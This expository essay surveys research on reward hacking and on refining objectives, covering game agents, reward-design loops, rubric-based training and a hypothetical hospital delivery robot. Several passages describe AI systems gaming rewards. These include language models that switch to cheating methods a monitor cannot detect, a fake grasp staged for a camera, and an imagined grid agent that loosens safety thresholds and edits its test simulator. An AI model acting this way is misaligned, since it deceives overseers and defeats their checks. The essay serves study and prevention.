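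Potential-based bonuses don't change which policy is best, so they preserve the intended behavior only if the task reward is already right. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon was the best policy under the game's score, and it would still be the best if a designer added potential-based bonuses for progress along the course. Adding such bonuses to P25's reward would leave the agent drinking forever.

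Most repairs can't take this form, because they are supposed to change which policy is best. If Sony AI had written its collision penalties for GT Sophy as differences in potential, they would not have changed which way of driving was best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, except rescaling the whole reward, can make a previously worse policy the best one in some environments. A designer who adds an ordinary penalty therefore has no general guarantee about what the agent will do instead.

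### Repairing only the exploits people can see

A designer also has to notice an exploit before repairing it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. An algorithm infers a reward function from these choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

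The people judging the clips knew what grasping was, but they saw the scene from a single angle, so a convincing fake grasp earned as much reward as a real one. This exploit worked only because it looked like success, whereas anyone watching the CoastRunners boat could see that it wasn't finishing the race.

The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This was a better repair than penalizing that hand position, because it probably exposed other fakes that depended on the same flat view. Some fakes might still fool people even with the lines. Collections of exploits can't show how common such fakes are, because they contain only exploits that somebody noticed.

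Researchers can measure this problem in language models by building in exploits that a monitor can't detect. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways, only one of which their monitor could detect. Without a penalty, the model used the detectable method on most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped using that method but used one of the undetected methods on about 26 percent of attempts, up from 1.6 percent before this training. The size of the penalty made little difference. Someone relying on the monitor could easily have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

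A much smaller model learned the same behaviour from simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for using certain emphatic words. The monitor detected "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but missed "indeed". When the researchers penalised the detected words, the model consistently used "indeed".

Ward and colleagues gave their monitors a fixed blind spot that a model could learn to exploit. Their results show what a penalty does in that situation, but not how often real monitors have such a blind spot.

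The arithmetic puzzles come from *Countdown-Code* (2026), which found that penalties worked well when the researchers could reliably tell whether the model had cheated. Cheating fell, and honest performance recovered and went on improving. Cheating also fell on tasks outside the training, dropping from 38 to 15 percent on one set of programming problems as the penalty increased. Penalties are evidently worth using against exploits that designers can detect, but a low rate of detected cheating is reassuring only if designers know how much the detector misses.

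Ward and colleagues also propose using a monitor without a penalty. They add two sets of parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only one set, which the researchers later delete. Otherwise it changes both. The monitor's verdict never alters the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by avoiding detection. On the arithmetic puzzles, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, including the kinds the monitor couldn't recognise, and the share of puzzles the model solved still rose by about 16 percentage points. The method worked best when the researchers also trained the model on a separate task with no opportunity to cheat, which designers won't always have.

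### When a patch moves the exploit

Even if people can see every exploit, penalising one may just lead the agent to another. Suppose a boat earns 8 points for finishing a race, 10 for circling a lagoon and 9 for shuttling between two buoys. If the designer penalises circling, the boat will shuttle. A designer who works this way needs a separate penalty for each exploit that earns more than finishing, unless one penalty covers several. Raising the reward for finishing to 11 would remove the incentive for both exploits, as long as the boat can't fake a finish.

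A repair can also create an opportunity for a new exploit. The outer wall in the hide-and-seek playground, for example, gave the hiders something to push ramps through. The StarCraft exploits are a doubtful example because it is unclear which came first.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied a long series of patches. They built 72 simulated systems of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration, and trained a language model to score well under each. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a written rule to close it and continued training. For 32 of the systems, they used real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. On average, the model rediscovered 61 percent of these loopholes without being told to look for any.

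The patches often blocked one strategy without changing the underlying arrangement that rewarded it, and the model kept finding subtler strategies. However, the experiment encouraged this by giving no reward to strategies that broke an existing patch and extra reward to those that beat the best score so far. Another language model simulated the consequences of each strategy. The results may therefore overstate how long exploits would keep appearing in a system where honest work earns almost as much reward as exploits.

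Liu and colleagues suggest that people could also use the loopholes to find weaknesses in rules. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a similar approach for coding tasks. A dedicated agent searched the training environments for exploits and found many that the developers had not seen during training. The developers kept repairing the environments and rerunning the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any of them.

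Patching can end, at least where developers control the files and permissions an agent can use. But the patching stopped when one particular agent found no more exploits, and a more capable agent might find others. Patching is also less suited to tasks such as creative writing, where an exploit may be a habit of style that a reward model overrates.

For such tasks, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for bad habits during training and updates the penalties as new ones appear. In clinical counselling and creative writing, the method allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method had found didn't stop the hacking. The method can still respond only after hacking has begun.

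### When the first failure is too costly

Waiting for an exploit to appear before repairing it is acceptable when the worst result is a formulaic short story, but not when it could be a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but a much greater risk of a catastrophic blackout.

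A designer who thought of this behaviour could rule it out, and Marklund and colleagues accept that the same is usually true of any single failure. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. If the agent is capable enough, a failure that nobody listed could be a disaster.

They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot that acts without any information about the world or its designer will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective will rearrange the world to suit that objective, and people will almost certainly hate the result. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance levels of these two robots.

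Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the written reward must contain about the true one if the agent is to stay above the threshold. In simplified notation:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

V is the threshold, and ε is close to the value of pursuing a random objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and grows as ε gets smaller. It roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. But that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to provide about 1/p alternatives, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach.

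The minimum number of bits the designer has to supply depends heavily on p. Suppose V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, which makes D about 4 bits. The minimum is then only 8 bits if p is one half, but at least 4 million bits if p is one in a million. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so supplying 4 million bits would take over four thousand times as many choices as the backflip did.

Marklund and colleagues think p is tiny because they define an outcome as a complete history of what the agent observes. They also assume that the value of one history reveals nothing about the value of any other. Under that assumption, an agent that learned to avoid one blackout would know nothing about a blackout that lasted a minute longer, but real learning systems generalise better than that.

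A second theorem partly allows for this by grouping outcomes of equal value. The agent then only has to reach a good group, which could be much easier. Marklund and colleagues argue that p might still be tiny, but they assume that an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach all of them. This is implausible for a group as broad as "the lights stay on", which includes both stormy and calm days. They could reply that the outcomes in such a broad group would never all be equally valuable, since an agent could keep the lights on in ways that people would find appalling. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how finely people's preferences divide the possible outcomes, which the theorem does not specify.

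The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises the written reward perfectly, and that the designer fixed this reward before the agent learned anything about the environment. It therefore doesn't apply when the designer keeps revising the objective. Marklund and colleagues recommend such revision as one way to reduce the risk, because the designer can respond to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

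They also suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises, for instance by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or stopping its training early. They prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a little information about the true reward can do better than an uninformed one if the limit is strict enough. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it. A designer who looks for it by gradually relaxing the limit until something goes wrong faces the original problem again.

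Revision can work if warning signs appear before serious damage, as they did when the physicists spotted the fusion agent's strategy. The imaginary grid agent would also leave a trace, because it has to change the safety thresholds before the blackout. Someone who reviewed every change to those thresholds could prevent the blackout, but only if the designer had thought to require that review.

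## Can the revision of objectives be automated?

Watching an agent, rewriting its reward and retraining it takes people a lot of time, and language models can now do most of this work. In the usual method, a language model reads a description of the task and writes code for several reward functions. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one, and a scoring program measures how well each policy does the task. The language model then reads a report on the best attempt and revises the reward function behind it, and the process repeats.

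Much of this work grew out of *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of a simulated environment, without its reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each of five rounds. On 24 of 29 robot tasks, the final rewards did at least as well as rewards written by experts.

On several tasks, Ma and colleagues also started the loop from an expert's reward. The resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one the loop produced on its own. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter to a task but are worse at building a reward from them. This fits the Hungry Thirsty study, in which people who knew the goal often chose the four reward values badly.

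### Pressing a button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 paper from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, illustrates one round of Eureka with a run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed a check for coding errors. The learning algorithm then trained one policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts, and the worst never did.

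Eureka kept the reward that had produced the best policy and discarded the other seven. It then gave the language model a record of how each component of that reward, such as the ones for reaching the button and pressing it, had changed during training. If the reaching component rose early while the pressing component stayed near zero, for example, the arm might be hovering beside the button, and the model could increase the reward for pressing. When Ma and colleagues left out these records and gave GPT-4 only the score, performance on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6 percent on average.

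The loop is looking for the reward function R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that training on R produces and F is the score for that policy. In the button task, F is the share of attempts in which the button goes down. The loop can correct almost any mistake in R that lowers F, but it treats F as given. Nobody has any doubt about whether a button should go down when the task is to press it, so here that does no harm.

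Later methods mostly changed how the loop searches. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree so that the model can return to abandoned ideas, but it still aims to maximise a given F. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) saves training time by first checking whether a revised reward ranks earlier successful runs above failed ones. Knox and colleagues had recommended a similar check for self-driving cars. The check works only if the runs have already been labelled as successes and failures.

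### Thirty ideas for a better loop

Researchers have proposed so many versions of the loop that it is hard to tell which parts help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addresses this with a benchmark called BIRD, which implements 14 published methods as different settings of one program. The researchers compared six of the methods using nearly the same amount of training for all but one, and found the differences between most of them surprisingly small. They then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on separately. Only four clearly helped:

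- keeping the policy from the moment in training when it earned the most reward
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- scoring policies by whether they completed the task
- letting the language model see four turns of its earlier conversation

By combining a few simple choices, the researchers built two new methods that came first and second overall on 21 tasks.

The researchers also measured whether the loop's rewards moved closer to each benchmark's reference reward. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the first rewards were already much closer to it than random rewards were, but further rounds didn't bring them closer. Out of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten, and a closer reward didn't reliably produce a better policy. So the loop improves behaviour without bringing its rewards closer to the benchmark's own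 objective, because it only searches for a reward that trains well with one particular algorithm. Human designers who work by trial and error also tend to overfit their rewards to the algorithm they use.

### Walking and crawling that nobody would recognise

To check whether high scores went with the behaviour people wanted, two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated every clip for completion (whether the policy did the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). On clips that both rated, the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

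The clearest failures came from tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the humanoids flailed wildly and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To find out whether this was a quirk of training, the researchers programmed two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the loophole was in the reference reward.

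In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The designers had included a term for contact force in the reference reward, but it didn't prevent this.

Two raters are enough to establish some of these findings. One backwards-hopping humanoid proves that the walking reward has a loophole, and the 3 kilonewtons were measured independently of anyone's opinion. The difference between 0.83 and 0.54 is much less certain, because it is based on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9 for completion and from 0.1 to 0.8 for naturalness. Both raters also knew the purpose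 of the study, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings, but the researchers had picked clips to cover a range of scores, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

The raters' confidence also varied by task. For walking and crawling, they gave the lowest possible naturalness rating 70 times out of 73 and were highly confident every time, which is how people respond to an unforeseen case. They were far less sure about tasks with robot arms, with high confidence in 60 percent of naturalness ratings on one benchmark and 47 percent on another. Few people have a view on the natural way for a mechanical arm to open a drawer, whereas everyone knows what walking looks like. The raters also saw some clips twice without warning. Their two naturalness ratings correlated at 0.71, compared with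 0.91 for completion, so part of their disagreement with each other may have come from individual inconsistency rather than from firm but differing standards.

### A judge that watches the video

If a score doesn't measure how a robot does its task, a model that watches the robot might still detect problems. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses such a model to revise rewards. In one task, a humanoid was supposed to push a package to a target, but under Eureka's reward it threw or kicked the package there. RDA splits the instruction into steps, has a vision-language model watch the policy and rate each step, and uses the model's explanations to revise the reward.

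On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's, with an average rating of 0.70 against 0.47, but completed the tasks slightly less often. The researchers wrote the instructions and another model rated the policies, so the result is weak evidence of how other people would have judged them.

For example, a humanoid was instructed to walk to a box, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. It leaned its torso on the box and pushed. RDA's judge flagged that the hands were barely touching the box. RDA then rewrote the step to require continuous contact with both hands, and multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so the humanoid got no reward for forward movement unless both hands touched the box. Over several rounds, the rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

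But the instruction doesn't mention hands, and a humanoid that leans on a box is maintaining contact with it. The language model added the requirement to use hands when it split the instruction into steps, and the loop then enforced it. Most people would probably agree with this guess. Still, someone who doesn't care how a heavy box gets pushed, or has never thought about it, would now have a robot with a firm rule that no person chose.

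An automated judge also has to be able to see the outcome it is rating. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a vision-language model rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and that people discovered the problem only when they looked at the clips. The model's completion ratings also differed most from the benchmark score on the best policies, by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every level of performance. A loop that relies on this model therefore gets less reliable ratings as its policies improve.

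### When the reward is a rubric

Open-ended questions have no simple automatic test for a good answer, so developers often use rubrics to train language models on them. Each question comes with a list of weighted criteria. A second model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The verifier may apply the rubric incorrectly, or the rubric may leave something out.

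They trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. Throughout training, they used a panel of three leading models to check whether the answers really met the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

| Verifier | Subject | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39 percent, rising to 65 percent |
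| Weak | Science | 63 percent, rising to 75 percent |
| Strong | Medicine | 15 to 21 percent throughout |
| Strong | Science | 19 to 28 percent throughout |

With the weak verifier, then, the model was mostly learning late in training to get credit it didn't deserve. The verifier's typical errors were accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and crediting a claim the answer never stated. The strong verifier made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

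A better verifier cannot make up for what the rubric omits. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of medical questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.07) but less accurate (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91).

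The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded them for avoiding something. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false claims. A short, correct answer with four of the facts scores 5 out of 10, while a rambling answer with eight of the facts and three false claims scores 8. False claims after the first don't lower the score. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easy to list what a good answer should contain and much harder to list all the ways an answer can mislead.

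The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, each version was trained only once, and the panel's models may share blind spots. The panel's preferences also matter. Nobody wants false medical claims, so the loss of accuracy exposes a gap in the rubric that its writers would recognise at once. The loss of concision is less clear-cut, because a frightened patient and a busy doctor may want answers of different lengths, and somebody has to decide how much extra reading the added detail is worth.

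### Attacking a rubric before training

The people who wrote FrontierCode's tasks tried to cheat their own grading criteria before anyone else could. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that automates this for rubrics. In one of the paper's examples, a question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that says Paris is the capital and is in Asia gets full marks.

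RubricArmor looks for answers like this before training starts. One model writes an answer that should satisfy the rubric despite a serious defect. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. Another model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row pass without a change.

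Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. The better answer scored higher under RubricArmor's rubrics 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.0 percent for the best rival method and 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics. On one set of questions, for example, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

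Writing out the bad answers was important. When the attacking model only described possible defects, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent. Without a concrete answer to check, some repairs probably penalised good answers for faults they didn't have. Accuracy was also lower, at 72.8 percent, when the model wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate defects.

The rubrics helped in training too. Yang and colleagues trained three language models with rubrics from several methods and measured the results in five ways, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. It kept its lead when the measures corrected for length and formatting, which suggests the models had not simply learned to pad their answers. But a language model judged these comparisons as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge inside RubricArmor misjudges a defect, the error can end up in the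 rubric.

### Who decides an undecided case?

All of these loops bring an objective closer to the verdicts of some judge, whether that is a benchmark score, a model watching a video or a model that looks for defects. This works well when the judge already has the right answer, as it does for Paris. It often does for encoding errors and unforeseen cases, because almost anyone would give the same verdict on them. But when a racing agent nudges a rival in a crowded channel, the designer may have no view on whether that is acceptable. The judge will still return a rating, the loop will build it into the reward, and the question will count as settled in later rounds.

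One reply is that a model could predict what the designer would decide. Models are fairly good at predicting people in general. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that they can reproduce ordinary people's judgments about what words mean, including whether a taco is a sandwich, which is close to Hart's question about whether a toy car is a vehicle. But it also found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different families. If 60 percent of people would allow the nudge and 40 percent would forbid it, a model's best single guess is always "allow". A loop that relies on that guess will allow every nudge, and the reward will not reflect the disagreement.

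Predicting one person's judgments is harder than predicting a group's overall preferences. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile from a study they had taken part in two years earlier. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real participants did. On individual judgments, however, they matched the real participants far less well than those participants matched themselves. They were also much more alike than real people, so a designer who used them to find contentious cases would probably miss some.

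*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a similar attempt, in which models saw examples of a person's past judgments before predicting new ones. They did well above chance, but there was no evidence that they did better than a program that always guessed the person's most frequent answer. Models newer than GPT-4o may predict individuals better, but if a person's answers vary from day to day, that limits how accurate any prediction can be.

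A system that accurately predicts people's quick judgments may still not give designers what they need. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on people's preferences became more flattering and relationship-seeking. People rewarded this behavior in short conversations, but the researchers worry about its long-term effects.

The other reply is that a model can ask a person for feedback. In one of the Eureka experiments, a person watched a humanoid learning to run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty other people then compared the result with a humanoid that Eureka had trained on its usual score. A large majority preferred the one trained with feedback, which ran a little slower but had a safer and steadier gait. Ma and colleagues added human feedback because the score may not match what people want, and some tasks may have no score. Shi and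 Knox also rely on a person's judgment.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested how much a model can learn by interviewing people. Some of their 388 participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others wrote a description of what they wanted or, in one of the tasks, labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases. One task was to decide which email addresses a program should accept, where people differ over details such as special characters and length. Another was to say when, if ever, it is right to steal a loaf of bread. The interviews often led to better predictions than the written descriptions did, and participants reported that the interviews took less effort.

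Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. A model that invents an awkward email address can therefore show someone an undecided case before any system exploits it, and the person then decides. But the participants judged the new cases right after the interview, so, as with criteria drift, the questions may have helped create some of the preferences that Li and colleagues say they drew out.

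## How should objectives be refined when exploits are the main feedback?

Asking people about awkward cases, as GPT-4 did in those interviews, can reveal a gap in an objective before any system exploits it. Software engineers have more systematic methods for finding such gaps, and some of these methods work on reward functions with little change. These methods will still miss some exploits, so a designer also needs a way to handle the ones that appear in training.

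### Start by denying the goal

People who write down what a system should do tend to describe the case where nothing goes wrong. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier present obstacle analysis, a method for finding what could defeat a goal before anyone builds the system.

An obstacle O to a goal G has to satisfy two conditions. Dom stands for the known facts about the setting, and ⊨ means "logically implies":

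{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The upper line means that the goal fails if O happens, and the lower line means that O is consistent with the known facts, so it could happen.

One of their examples is a program that schedules meetings. The goal is that everyone who is invited, knows about the meeting and finds the date convenient will attend. To find obstacles, an engineer first denies the goal by supposing that somebody was invited, informed and free but never came. The engineer then asks what attendance requires and denies each requirement to get an obstacle. The meeting has to take place, so one obstacle is that the organisers keep postponing it. The date has to remain convenient, so another is a last-minute problem for the participant. The participant also has to have the right date in mind, so a third is that they believe the wrong one.

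The same steps work for any goal of the form "whenever C holds, T eventually follows". If T can happen only when P holds, then a candidate obstacle is

◊(C ∧ □¬P)

which means that at some point C holds and, from then on, P never does.

A list of obstacles is only as complete as the facts used to write it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier discuss an example, based on a real incident, in which an aircraft's software enables reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning. The designers had assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving along a runway, but they don't if they are not out, if something blocks them, or if they slide on a film of water (aquaplaning). Someone who didn't know about aquaplaning would leave it off the list, and the method wouldn't reveal the omission unless they looked for more facts about wheels.

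Once engineers have an obstacle, they can deal with it in several ways.

| Resolution | Example from the meeting scheduler |
|---|---|
| Prevent the obstacle | Send reminders so that nobody forgets |
| Weaken the goal | Expect attendance only from people who had enough notice |
| Replace the goal | Ask people when they are free instead of relying on electronic diaries |
| Give the job to someone else | Ask a busy participant's secretary |
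| Limit the damage | Let people send apologies |
| Accept the risk | Do nothing |

The choice of resolution should depend on how likely the obstacle is and how much harm it would do, but van Lamsweerde and Letier leave that analysis outside their paper. Their rule of thumb is to prefer the resolution that removes more obstacles when costs are similar. They also warn that a new goal can interfere with existing ones, so engineers may have to check for conflicts again after each repair.

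They tried the method on the London ambulance service, whose dispatch system failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry report, derived the obstacles and compared them with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred, such as a crew taking an order intended for another ambulance, and many that had not. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because anyone who derives obstacles from a report on two failures knows roughly which ones to look for. There was also no comparison with engineers who analysed the same system without the method.

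### A hospital robot rewarded for speed

Suppose a hospital is training a robot to carry medicines from a basement pharmacy to the wards. The robot earns 30 points for each delivery and loses a point for every minute the delivery takes. The hospital wants every medicine the pharmacy hands over to reach the ward in good condition and before the patient needs it.

The negated goal is that a medicine leaves the pharmacy but never reaches a nurse in a usable state. For the delivery to succeed, the robot has to reach the ward, a nurse has to take the parcel, and the contents have to survive the journey. The obstacles are therefore a closed fire door, an empty nurses' station and a broken vial.

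Van Lamsweerde and Letier mostly had in mind people and machines that fail by accident. With a trained agent, a designer can also ask whether an obstacle would raise the reward. The robot loses points when a fire door is closed, so training will teach it to find another way. It also loses points while waiting for a nurse, but it can avoid the wait by tipping the parcel onto an empty desk. If a nurse takes four minutes to arrive on average, the robot gains an average of four points per trip by doing this, and a capable learning algorithm will very probably discover it. The harm could be serious, since anybody could pick up the drugs, so the hospital should prevent it by awarding the 30 points only when a nurse scans the parcel. If the parcel were a box of paper towels, the hospital could accept the risk.

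Asking what could defeat a goal only works if somebody has stated the goal. If a robot's only stated goal is to deliver medicine, this question won't reveal that the robot might push past a patient on crutches, because doing so speeds up the delivery.

### When the test is wrong

Random testing can find cases that nobody would have derived. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool for testing Haskell programs. The programmer states a property that should always hold, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs and reports any that break it. This approach is now called property-based testing.

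One of their examples concerns a function that reverses lists. Suppose a programmer states that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the original order. QuickCheck might test this with [2] and [−2, 1]. Reversing the joined list gives [1, −2, 2], but under the stated property the result should be [2, 1, −2]. The function is correct, but the programmer should have specified that the reversed lists also change places.

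Claessen and Hughes observed that the errors they found were divided "roughly evenly" among the program, the specification and the code that generates the test inputs. They give no counts, and the proportions would surely differ for other programmers. In one case study, they found errors in the specification but none in the program. They had written that applying a certain kind of substitution twice should have the same effect as applying it once, which seemed obvious. It is false when the substitution is circular, because replacing x with something that contains x never ends. Getting the specification right may have taken more work than writing the program.

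When a designer sees an exploit, the reward may be wrong, the policy may be badly trained, or the simulator may allow something that could never happen in reality. In the hide-and-seek experiment, for example, agents surfed on boxes because of a fault in the simulated physics. Penalizing them for standing on boxes would have ruled out some legitimate tactics.

Property-based testing can also check a reward function before training. A designer might state that adding a pointless detour to a route never raises its score, then have a computer score thousands of random routes with and without detours. CoastRunners would fail this test if a detour circled the lagoon enough times. A useful property for the hospital robot is that putting a parcel down and picking it up again never earns points.

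Passing such tests can be misleading. Claessen and Hughes tested a program that tries to make two expressions match. It passed every test, but in over 95 percent of the relevant ones, one of the expressions was a single variable, which makes matching trivial. A better generator reduced the share of trivial cases to between 20 and 25 percent. Even with varied inputs, a fault that affects 3 percent of them has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of escaping 100 tests. The problem is worse with a trained agent, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward. A situation that comes up in one of a million random routes may come up on every trip after the agent has learned to cause it.

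Two other techniques in the paper are useful for finding and understanding exploits. Claessen and Hughes compared one theorem-proving program with another and found three bugs, all due to unjustified assumptions about the input. Andy Gill, who used QuickCheck to develop a library for laying out text, extended it to look for smaller versions of each counterexample, which made the bugs quicker to understand. He realized from one of the problems he found that he had conflated two concepts. A designer could shorten an exploit in the same way, by looking for the shortest episode in which the agent still earns reward it shouldn't.

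### Good results that the criteria reject

If designers learn only from exploits, they will keep making the objective stricter, and they may never notice that they have ruled out a good solution. They need to test the objective against good results as well as bad ones.

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use known failures to refine their criteria. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, that could have many right answers. At least three curators work on each task and must agree at every step. They list what the user asked for and what the user would reasonably expect without saying so. For instance, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would need advice on preparing for cold weather. The curators then try the criteria on good and bad pilot results, and revise them until valid alternatives pass and known failures lose marks.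 They finalize the criteria before the agents in the evaluation start work.

The criteria are split by how a grader can check them. A program checks arithmetic and file structure, and a language model checks factual claims against the web pages the agent cites. The model also scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of a 1, a 3 and a 5. This leaves fewer questions to judgment, where people are least likely to agree.

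Two people used the finished criteria to score 72 parts of the results and still disagreed on some of them. Their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model's agreement with them was nearly the same, at 0.63. Huang and colleagues also planted false claims in the agents' work, and their method detected 90.7 percent of them. These results support the finished scoring system, but they don't show how much the revisions helped, because they include no comparison with the criteria the curators started from.

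The curators also had to imagine the users. In one task, the user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and wants a quick check of the market. An agent lost marks for not checking whether local rules allow such rentals. Few people would call that unfair, but in less obvious cases three curators can agree on an expectation that the user never had.

### Seven steps

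These methods and the ones from earlier studies can be combined into a procedure. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, and the support for individual steps varies a lot.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Record expected verdicts before training | Argued for, partly because hindsight distorts later reports |
| Search for exploits, cheapest methods first | Partly tested: assisted reward design helped 14 experts, and RubricArmor's attacks improved rubrics |
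| Classify each exploit by the four readings | Argued for only |
| Choose a repair | Argued for, with the worked examples of van Lamsweerde and Letier |
| Retest old exploits and unseen cases, using a second learning algorithm | Argued for, based on experiments in which rewards suited only one algorithm |
| Log the reason for each change | Argued for only |
| Stop according to a rule set in advance | In use, but without evidence on which rule is best |

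Designers should start with the checks that take the least effort, so that they can discover problems, such as the robot tipping medicines onto an empty desk, before an expensive run. Rereading the reward and denying the stated goals take almost no effort, and random tests of the reward function take a little programming. Short training runs, like the ones mathematicians used with AlphaEvolve, should come next, followed by full runs.

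Classifying an exploit matters because each kind needs a different response. A designer working alone can correct an encoding error. An unforeseen case needs a repair and a search for similar cases. An undecided case needs a decision before a repair, and a changed aim means that some earlier verdicts are out of date. It would be easy to give several designers the same records and check whether they classify the exploits the same way.

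### The robot that kept the lift

The hospital robot can illustrate all seven steps. Before any training, the designer, a nurse and a porter each read 20 short descriptions of things the robot might do. They separately write down whether each action is acceptable and how sure they are. All three say that the robot must not leave medicines unattended or stop in a doorway while it plans its route. None of the descriptions mentions a lift.

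The team then looks for exploits. They first suppose that the delivery goal isn't met and ask how the robot could still earn the reward. This turns up the case of the empty desk, so they make the reward depend on a nurse's scan. Random tests of the reward function find nothing more. But in a short training run, the robot returns to the basement after each delivery and stands in the lift doorway until the next parcel is ready. This stops the door from closing and keeps the lift there for the robot's next trip. The robot avoids its usual three-minute wait and earns three more points per trip, but people upstairs have to wait for the lift or take the stairs.

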